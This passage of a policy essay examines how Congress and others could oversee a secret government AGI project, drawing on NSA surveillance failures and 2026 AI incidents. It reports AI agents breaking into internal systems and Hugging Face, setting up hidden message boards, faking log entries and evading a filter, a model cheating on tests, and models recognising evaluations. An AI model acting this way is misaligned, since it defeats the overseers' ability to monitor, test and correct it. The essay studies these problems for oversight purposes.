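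The courts have so far given that power mixed protection. In August a federal court in California ruled that one of the two designations was unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements. On September 25 the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, which rested on a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the judges found it enough that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that the company had objected to a possible operation. They did not require proof that Anthropic had acted with malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judges also thought it relevant that Anthropic could in theory change the model through updates.

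The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, since a model that stops cooperating during a military operation could cost lives. But a rule that treats any possible refusal as a security risk would leave companies little room to set limits. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider its ruling. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that companies could not keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. Anthropic has also challenged the ruling.

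If the government merged the laboratories into a project, no independent supplier would be left that could refuse it. Individual researchers could still object or resign, but without a company's lawyers or its freedom to take a dispute to court in public. A joint venture might preserve some of the companies' power to resist if they kept their own boards, other customers and a contractual right to withdraw.

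### Keeping more of the work in the open

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that a national AGI program should be public and civilian, like Apollo. Chessen is a former diplomat, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They believe a country gains more from using AI well throughout its economy than from inventing it first. Their program would therefore pay for AI education, help small businesses adopt the technology and support civilian uses in medicine and schools. It would also fund safety research, energy supply and approaches to AI that companies neglect.

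They also think a secret military project would damage public trust. Nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, by their count, but its association with weapons helped turn the public against it. A race to build power plants and data centers would also suit China, which plans 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035. They put the yearly cost of either kind of program at about $100 billion in today's economy, but Berg and Ho's estimate for Apollo is more than twice that.

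Apollo's openness helped its overseers. After a fire killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967, NASA published its investigation and Congress held public hearings. NASA had kept a harsh internal report on the main contractor from Congress, and Senator Walter Mondale used the hearings to ask about it. He and a journalist could find out about the report because the public knew that the program existed and who was building the spacecraft.

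An Apollo-style program would still keep its model weights secret, because Chessen and Martell want to protect advanced models from theft, but its purpose, budget and leadership would be public. A classified program could also run alongside it, just as the CORONA satellites photographed the Soviet Union throughout the 1960s while NASA publicly prepared for the moon landing. Congress would then have a large group of outside engineers who could tell it what the classified work should cost and what it could achieve.

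One critic of Aschenbrenner accepts his forecast of enormous investment and very capable AI, but doubts that the government would need to take over the industry. Electricity, steel and computing are essential to the military, and private companies produce most of them. Governments usually buy such things on the open market and keep only the last stages of weapons production secret. An enemy can understand electricity and still be unable to build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controlled so much of the process, from raw material to finished bomb.

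By this argument, AI would resemble electricity if it remained an input that each user must combine with private data, special software and other equipment. The NSA's arrangement with Anthropic looks much like that, since the company trains a model for many customers and a few engineers adapt it for secret work inside the agency. The argument fails if a finished model can adapt itself to such work. An AGI able to plan and carry out a cyberattack with little help would be closer to a complete weapon, and its weights would need protection from the moment training ended.

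If only the last steps were secret, customers, rivals and outside researchers would still be able to see the model being developed. Overseers could then concentrate on how agencies used it. The existing rules are better suited to overseeing use than development, since the requirement for a presidential finding covers covert action abroad but probably not training a model.

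## Whether overseers could understand what they are shown

Officials can leave a committee uninformed about a secret program because they are hiding the facts or because they don't have them. The NSA knew what it was collecting when James Clapper gave the Senate a misleading answer about it in 2013. Subpoenas, sworn testimony and whistleblower protections can get such facts out of an agency. They help much less if a committee asks whether an AI system would deceive its operators and nobody in the laboratory knows. Someone would first have to run experiments, and the committee would need people able to judge the results.

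### Secrecy around an opaque system

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and a former lawyer at the National Security Council, calls the use of AI in secret national security decisions a "double black box" in her 2025 book of that name. Her summary in Just Security, *The Double Black Box*, describes the outer box as the secrecy of those decisions. The inner box is an AI system whose users, and generally its programmers, cannot see how it reached a recommendation. An overseer who gets past the secrecy may therefore find that officials can't explain the decision.

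Government lawyers face this problem early. In *Losing public law values*, a book excerpt from the Miller Center, Deeks points out that a lawyer can ask an official what he considered, but can't easily learn which factors an algorithm weighed. Lawyers also struggle to trace the data a system learned from, particularly if a contractor trained it, so they may not discover that an agency collected some of that data without a required warrant. Some statutes and treaties seem to assume that a person will make certain judgments, so it is unclear whether an agency may leave them to a machine.

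Deeks expects power to shift from lawyers to engineers, who make legal choices when they design and train a system. In *The Double Black Box*, a podcast interview about the book, Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja (2025) discuss an experiment that shows how this happens. Lisa Shay and her colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that would detect speeding from real driving records. One group had to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. The three groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets to the same drivers, because the programmers had to decide questions such as whether three seconds over the limit counted and whether the weather mattered. Speed limits are among the clearest laws, and a rule about which Americans' messages an AI system may learn from would leave much more for engineers to decide.

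Members of Congress have the same difficulty with less technical help. Deeks writes that Congress as a whole was "woefully undereducated about AI", at least before mid-2023. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, explains that legislators may not know that an AI tool produced a key intelligence report, or why an AI-powered weapon failed, so they can't tell which incidents deserve an investigation. They may also be reluctant to look, since both parties want to beat China at AI. Executive branch officials are not necessarily better informed. In interviews with staff of the National Security Commission on AI, many freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts.

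Deeks expects little from the courts, which hear few national security cases and tend to defer to the executive in those they do hear. She sees some hope in the surveillance court, because its judges already work with secret material and could ask how an AI tool had identified a suspect. She thinks they would want to know about its training data and error rates, but Patel is not convinced that they would ask. Blame is also hard to assign. Outsiders often can't tell whether the CIA or the Pentagon carried out a drone strike, and when an AI system is involved, its developers and trainers might be responsible too.

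Alan Rozenshtein, who conducted the interview and now works at Anthropic, objected that people are black boxes too. They often give false reasons for what they do, and believe them. Deeks answered that Congress can call a cabinet secretary and keep asking questions until it gets closer to the truth. An AI system can also be questioned, but its explanations may be made up. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit, but when the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one.

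Deeks wrote mainly about agencies that use AI tools, and she assumed that AGI was not imminent. She told Rozenshtein that AGI would probably magnify the problem. The problem would also be different for a project that is developing a system rather than using one. Lawyers reviewing a system that picks military targets can compare its past choices with the laws of war and count the mistakes, but they can't do this for a training run, because the system doesn't exist yet and its builders can only estimate what it will be able to do.

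### An agency that misunderstood its own program

Deeks mentions a precedent that did not involve AI, in which officials misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and misinformed the surveillance court. Declassified court papers from 2009 show how this happened in the telephone records program. The NSA was supposed to search the records using only phone numbers it had reasonable grounds to link to certain terrorist groups. The court had approved the collection partly because of this restriction.

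The agency also automatically compared each day's incoming records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 (about 11 percent) had met the standard. The NSA had broken the rule every day since the court first approved the program in May 2006.

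Throughout that time, the agency had told the court that every foreign number on the list met the standard. An NSA lawyer drafted this description in August 2006 and asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true". Nobody corrected it, and the agency repeated it in every later report. The people who checked the draft had apparently understood its terms differently. The NSA's director also told the court that there was "no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the system.

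Justice Department officials noticed the discrepancy in a meeting with the NSA on January 9, 2009. The government notified the court on January 15 and shut the alert list down on January 24 (U.S. government, *Report of the United States*, 2009). Between those two dates, the NSA tried to fix the list by replacing it with one of about 27,000 approved numbers, but about 600 of them had skipped a required legal review (NSA, 2009).

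Other violations did not involve the list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the records using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. The NSA retrained them and changed the software so that analysts had to acknowledge that they were entering the restricted records. One analyst then failed to install the new version, and two others used 280 unchecked numbers even though the change was in place.

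In March 2009 Judge Reggie Walton wrote that the NSA had violated the privacy rules so often that the rules had "never functioned effectively". In the *Memorandum of the United States* (2009), the government had conceded that its descriptions to the court were inaccurate but asked him to leave the court's order unchanged. He refused to treat another technical fix as proof that the problem was solved. He let the NSA keep collecting the phone records but required it to get the court's permission for each search unless a life was in imminent danger.

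Walton also doubted that confusion explained everything. The NSA claimed that some staff thought the rule covered only "archived" records. He said this reading "strains credulity" and suggested that the agency had handled the records like data it collected under looser rules. When an agency pleads ignorance, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is being truthful or making an excuse. An AGI project could plead ignorance more often, because there would be a great deal that its staff really didn't know.

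The NSA eventually worked out what its system was doing. A team of engineers, lawyers and analysts drew a diagram of the whole program and checked its 248 sub-components against 93 requirements. By late June they had found nine new areas of concern. The agency's own compliance office had never audited one of the databases before 2009 because it did not know the database existed. The review did not end the violations, and Homan and Kincaid (2014) note that the NSA told the court about more mishandled data in September.

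So overseers have already dealt with a secret agency that did not understand its own technology. But people had designed all 248 sub-components, and the NSA worked out how they fitted together in a few months of ordinary engineering work. A similar review of an AGI project could cover its databases, access controls and logs, and would probably find the same kind of muddle there. It could not explain the model's behavior in the same way, because nobody designed the individual numbers in a trained AI model.

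### What OpenAI learned late

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, similarly surprised OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an outage on July 4 led the company to discover that its agents had broken into an internal store of software packages and had been using it as a message board. OpenAI cleared the board, closed the security hole by July 6 and resumed training, believing it had fixed the problem. Two days later, the agents had built a new message board in a completely different way.

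They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, most heavily from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that autonomous agents had broken in. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alert about unusual activity until July 19. According to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI's internal investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and OpenAI realized that it was investigating the attack Hugging Face had announced.

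OpenAI has since admitted that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the behavior had emerged more than two months before the break-in and that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Both OpenAI and the NSA fixed one fault and soon had another of the same kind. But the NSA's analysts had made careless mistakes, while OpenAI's agents were looking for ways around the restrictions.

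In August OpenAI learned of a separate intrusion from June. Delays like these would undermine the legal duty to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", because an agency can report only what it knows. On July 17, OpenAI's executives could have told a committee in good faith that they knew of no connection between their agents and the attack.

A classified project might take even longer to find out what its agents had done. OpenAI made the connection because Hugging Face had announced the attack and the two companies could talk freely. A company attacked by a secret project's agents would not know whom to call. If it went to the FBI, the investigators might not be cleared to know the project existed, and the project's security staff might be reluctant to share information with them.

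Developers have two main ways to find out what a model is likely to do, and both have become less dependable. One is to read its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task before acting. OpenAI says it now examines this text more closely, but reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, is harder to monitor. The other is to test the model, but models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test records and records of real use. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told the two apart much better than chance, though not as well as people did.

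A safety test is useful to a committee only if the model would behave the same way when it is not being tested. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test would pass, and the developer might report the result sincerely believing the model was safe. Penalties for lying to Congress would not prevent this, because the developer would not be lying.

### Copies, reruns and logs

In other respects, an AI model is easier to investigate than an intelligence officer. Investigators can put a thousand copies of it in the same situation and change a single detail to see what difference it makes, which nobody could do with the staff who ran the Iran-contra operation. They can also read a log of everything the model did, often with its written reasoning.

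METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, used such logs to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had received a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve as intended and were looking for a way to cheat. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others.

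The logs also showed that the agents mostly attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. News reports had said that they did it to steal the answers to their exercises, but they had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of finding one another. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check. Investigators could seldom establish a shared motive, and a shared mistake, in such detail for several hundred people.

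The investigators needed a lot of access to do this. Three of them spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine of its researchers, and used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR says the return visits greatly deepened its understanding, so an inspector who could see only the first selection would have missed a good deal.

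OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation would cover, excluded questions about how well its safeguards worked, and could remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admit that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text, but they stand by their findings. An inspector general with legal authority over a classified project wouldn't need an invitation, although the CIA's director, for example, can halt an investigation by that agency's inspector general.

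The investigators could not rerun the model responsible for most of the attack because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR therefore had to rely on records, and at least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked while experimenting with ways to doctor their logs. The fakes that METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could not rule out better ones. Overseers would need logs that the agents could not access, and an assurance that the project would preserve a working copy of any model involved in an incident.

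There was also far too much for people to read. Most of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. Even if each of the 1,300 had been one million tokens long, or roughly 750,000 words, one person reading eight hours a day would have needed more than 30 years. METR gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had written a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies by the copies, but were not confident that they would have caught any.

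Anyone overseeing a secret project with thousands of agents would face the same choice about which model should read the logs. The project's own model might be the only one able to follow them, but it would also be the model under suspicion. A public model from another company would be more independent but might miss things. Reading the logs also only establishes what happened. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has said that a full inquiry would also look for the cause in the model's training, which could take weeks or months.

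Interpretability research, which studies the activity inside a model, can help somewhat to explain what causes a model's behavior. In another experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a model with a hidden aim of exploiting flaws in how an automatic system scored its answers, then asked four other teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all discovered the aim, using methods that included examining the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its replies, as a customer would, failed to discover it.

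That result suggests that a committee may not learn much from a demonstration. It is only modest evidence that inspectors with full access would succeed, because the researchers had planted the aim and the teams were looking for something wrong. In a secret project, no one would already know the answer. Anthropic's method for tracing the addition problem also has limits. The company said that the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and that a short prompt could take a person hours to analyze.

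### Who would do the checking

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's civilian testing office, has little capacity for this kind of work. It belongs to the Commerce Department and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The computing for METR's six-day investigation alone would have used up 4 percent of CAISSI's annual funding. The White House wanted $9 billion for the spy agencies' chips, which is 900 times what CAISSI receives in a year.

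The center also has no permanent leader. The Commerce Department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. The head of the center's parent institute now fills in. The center no longer publishes its research.

Its independence is also in doubt. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that center staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and influence. For a classified AGI project, the first concern is more serious, because the White House would probably sponsor the project and would have its own reasons to want good test results.

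Congress cannot easily do the testing itself. The House and Senate intelligence committees each have a few dozen staff and do not publish how many have technical training. Patel asks whether members and their staff could evaluate detailed information about AI systems even if agencies provided it. Congress had more expertise of its own from 1972 to 1995, when its Office of Technology Assessment studied scientific questions for congressional committees. When Congress closed the office to save money, it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $20 million a year. Congress's audit office, which has seldom examined the CIA, has had a science and technology team since 2019.

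Committees can also bring in outside experts. In the late 1990s the Senate Intelligence Committee recruited scientists and engineers to a Technical Advisory Group, which warned that the NSA was not keeping up with new communications technology. A similar group for an AGI project would be harder to assemble, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that would build the AGI. The committee would have to find experts who had left those companies recently enough to be useful and no longer held shares in them.

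Overseers without technical training can still catch some problems. Justice Department officials exposed the alert list in 2009 by talking to the NSA about how it worked, and they did not need engineering training to see that it broke the rule. Deeks suggests that committees routinely ask officials to explain an AI system's decisions, so that agencies have a reason to build systems that can provide explanations. If a system made too many mistakes, Congress could cut off its funding until the error rate fell.

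An oversight committee could make reasonably good use of a reported error rate for a system that picks out missile sites in photographs, because analysts can later check whether the missiles were there. For AGI, the committee might want to know how often the system would disobey an order to shut down. The project could estimate this from tests, but the system might recognize the tests and behave differently in them than it would in real use.

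## Speed of AI progress and speed of oversight

Even a sound assessment of an AI model can arrive too late to be of much use. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a risk report that considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, could cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its argument, but did not publish this review until May 8. That day it also added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model, to its public chart. Three months is quick for an outside review, and congressional inquiries usually take far longer.

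### Deadlines, inquiries and new models

The law on secret programs sets some short deadlines, such as those for emergency findings and urgent whistleblower complaints. These deadlines limit how long officials can take to record a decision or report a problem, but not how long Congress then takes to investigate or change the law. Funding follows a yearly cycle, and agencies start drafting their budget requests more than a year before they can spend the money.

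AI companies can replace their best model several times in a budget year. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. The last column of the table shows how much longer the tasks that AI models can complete would get during each interval if their length doubled every four months.

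| Clock | Interval | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight: written finding after an emergency decision | 48 hours | 1% |
| Oversight: urgent complaint reaches the committees | 21 days | 13% |
| Oversight: Super Intelligence Force's report | 120 days | Twofold |
| Oversight: president must share or justify again a notice limited to the Gang of Eight | 180 days | 2.8-fold |
| Oversight: budget year | 12 months | 8-fold |
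| Oversight: Church Committee | 15 months | 13-fold |
| Oversight: Senate study of CIA detention | 69 months | No meaningful figure |
| AI: Anthropic finishes training three new models | About 4 months | Twofold |
| AI: open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones | About 4 months | Twofold |

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted to examine how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The CIA made the committee's staff read the documents, which ran to more than six million pages, in a building it controlled, after contractors had screened them. The committee approved its report in December 2012, then spent two more years getting a summary declassified and published. Much of the delay came from arguments over secrecy, so a similar inquiry could go faster if the agency cooperated, but it would still be hard to finish within four months.

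### What the four-month figure measures

METR's *time horizon* compares AI models with people. METR pays skilled programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists to complete a set of tasks, and times them. It then gives a model the same tasks, normally six attempts at each, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needed. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success.

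GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The figure measures how hard tasks are by how long they take people, and the model itself usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks have clear instructions and software can score them. The people METR times also know as little about the project beforehand as a new hire would, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do an experienced employee's daily work.

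The horizon has recently doubled about every four months, but this figure depends on which years and tasks METR includes. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 with a new set of tasks, compared with 109 days with the old set. Since 2019, the doubling time has been about 196 days.

The newest individual readings are much less reliable than the trend because METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the point where a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model can't do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore warns that any reading above 16 hours is unreliable. Even below that level, the uncertainty is large. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 (Lee,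 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests so often that its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted those attempts. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. In March, METR (2026) described a modeling mistake and reported that correcting it had lowered estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those for older models much less.

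On November 20 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are "getting harder to measure". Models kept improving at tasks that software can check, but did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't find any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

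### How far AI could move during an inquiry

If the time horizon doubles every four months, it would double 3.75 times, growing about 13-fold, during an inquiry as long as the Church Committee's 15 months. A committee that began such an inquiry when models could do eight-hour tasks would report when they could do tasks of about 108 hours, nearly three weeks of full-time work. The horizon would double in the 120 days that the Super Intelligence Force has to write its report.

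This is only an illustration. A model with a horizon 13 times as long is not 13 times as dangerous, or 13 times as good at persuading people or designing weapons. The result also depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. Over 15 months, the horizon would grow fivefold with a doubling time of 196 days and 35-fold with one of 89 days.

The calculation becomes meaningless over five years. Sixty months contain 15 doublings, which would turn a 16-hour horizon into about 524,000 hours, or some 260 years of one person's full-time work. Nobody could time a person on a task like that, and an employer would divide it among many people. The result also depends heavily on the doubling time, since five-year growth would be about 640-fold at 196 days and about 1.5-million-fold at 89 days. Growth could also slow at any time if money, electricity or ideas ran short.

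Findings about what the project's model can do, or whether its safeguards work, may be obsolete within months. But if a committee establishes whether an official lied to it, who approved a training run, and what the safety staff had told them, those findings will be just as useful two years later. An inquiry like the Church Committee's could therefore still establish responsibility in a secret AGI project, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the next training run was safe.

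### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The four-month trend could speed up if AI models help build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. A better model writes code and runs experiments more quickly, so its developers finish the next model sooner. If each round shortens the next, progress keeps accelerating, and overseers have less time to check each model before its developers use it to build another.

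The argument has a gap, because research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the contest between these two forces. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same level of ability with less computing power. A gain in efficiency affects the rate of further gains by two routes. It makes the next discovery easier or harder directly, and it also produces more capable models, which help with the research. The authors express each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 percent change in another. Progress accelerates by itself if:

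a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the direct effect of efficiency on the rate of discovery, b is the effect of more capable models on that rate, and c is the effect of efficiency on capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5, b is 0.8 and c is 0.4. Then a + bc is 0.82, so progress would gradually slow if the developer added no staff or chips. If better models raised b to 1.5, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate without any additions. In most industries a alone is well below 1, so those industries need more and more researchers to keep improving at a steady rate.

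Cunningham and colleagues then turn to real data, measuring capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. They estimate that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for the loop to sustain itself. The actual figure has been around 9 percent since AI coding agents appeared. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the figure has been rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining in the near future.

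Other researchers are more worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, published a paper in September 2026 with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. The magazine Exame reported that the paper includes tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The same month, Anthropic published an index in which the share of its AI research led by its own models rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. But people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

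Anthropic has also set a warning threshold, the point at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached that point. Anthropic invited METR to check, and four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

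The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5 and casts doubt on the August finding. thezvi quotes its main figures in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, and its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. If 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, then AI alone had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is below the company's line, but the uncertainty is wide enough that Anthropic may have crossed it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought from her reading of the report that it already had.

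Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A skeptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". A classified project could give the same reason, backed by law, for redacting a report to Congress.

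The parts Anthropic did publish suggest that large gains for individual workers add up to much smaller gains for the company. Staff using its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Anthropic says its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it admits that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Yet its models improved only about twice as fast. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, and some probably comes from work that AI doesn't speed up much, such as waiting for a large experiment to finish or deciding which experiment to run.

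Progress at twice the old pace is also compatible with the view of Cunningham and colleagues that the loop can't yet sustain itself. Their test is whether progress would accelerate if staff and the number of chips stayed fixed, but Anthropic's computing power grew throughout the period METR studied. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times as it received more data.

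Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI. It found that the tasks models can handle in real research are much shorter than METR's tests suggest. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80 percent success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts had implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not released comparable figures, so he and METR may both be right about the companies they studied.

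The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even rapid advances in AI take decades to change society, mainly because organizations must redesign their work, train people and satisfy regulators. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to rebuild their plants around them. This is a good reason to doubt that an AGI would transform the economy in a few months, but it is less reassuring about a secret project with a single powerful customer. That customer could use a model for cyberattacks or further AI research without waiting for hospitals or insurers to adopt it. But government agencies face delays too, as the NSA did when it lacked the chips to run the latest commercial models.

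On balance, the evidence suggests that progress has sped up at one leading company, most likely mainly because of AI, but it does not establish a runaway process. Oversight would have trouble even without one. If the doubled pace continued, then during an inquiry as long as the Church Committee's, the company would make as much progress as it used to make in two and a half years.

### Who could stop the work

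An inquiry is slow because investigators must find evidence and agree on what it means, but officials can decide to stop a program without doing either. Intelligence officials often decide important matters in days. On September 17, 2001, six days after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized the CIA to capture and detain suspected terrorists. On January 22, 2009, two days after taking office, President Obama ordered the agency to close its prisons, before the Senate committee had voted to begin its study. Fast technical progress doesn't rule out stopping a project in time, provided that someone with the authority to stop it knows enough and wants to do so.

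In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported pausing some of their work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said on August 18 that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned run of this type stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside hacking tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

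OpenAI reacted faster to the next incident. On September 20, one of its agents got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that run and, by September 25, had said it would also pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. A few days later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model.

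No law or court made either company pause, and both were competing hard for customers and investors. So a pause is possible even in a race. But the companies chose what to pause and when to restart, and outsiders could do little to check that they had done what they said. OpenAI's first pause followed an attack that its victim had already made public. A secret project might not face that public pressure.

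Nearly everyone able to stop a classified project quickly would also be responsible for its success. The project's director could probably halt a single training run, the head of the department in charge could suspend the whole program, and the president could overrule either. A company working under contract might withdraw its staff, but it would risk the treatment the Pentagon gave Anthropic. Congressional leaders who knew about the project could object within hours, but Congress could force a pause only through the budget or a new law, and a court could do so only if someone sued.

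How long a pause officials could accept would probably depend on how they saw the race with China. Suppose the president believes that the project is four months ahead of China's best effort. A two-week pause to repair a fault would use up about an eighth of that lead, which might seem acceptable. A pause for a 15-month inquiry would last almost four times as long as the lead itself. Officials who believed these figures might accept short stops for repairs but refuse to wait for Congress. The estimate of China's progress would also come from agencies that answer to the president.

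Even an organization that wants to be cautious feels this pressure. Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, but President Trump did not. The companies could at least support a slowdown publicly and see how their rivals responded. The director of a secret project couldn't announce a pause, and couldn't easily tell whether a foreign project had paused too.

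The Manhattan Project continued after its original race with Germany had ended. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was not close to having an atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined only because he feared a German bomb, and he left that December. At his superiors' request, he told his colleagues that he was leaving for personal reasons.

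## Whether mistakes could be corrected afterwards

American intelligence oversight has mostly corrected mistakes after the harm was done, with a leak or an inquiry followed by a new law. This works only if someone discovers the mistake, courts and legislators can still act on it, and at least part of the harm can be reversed.

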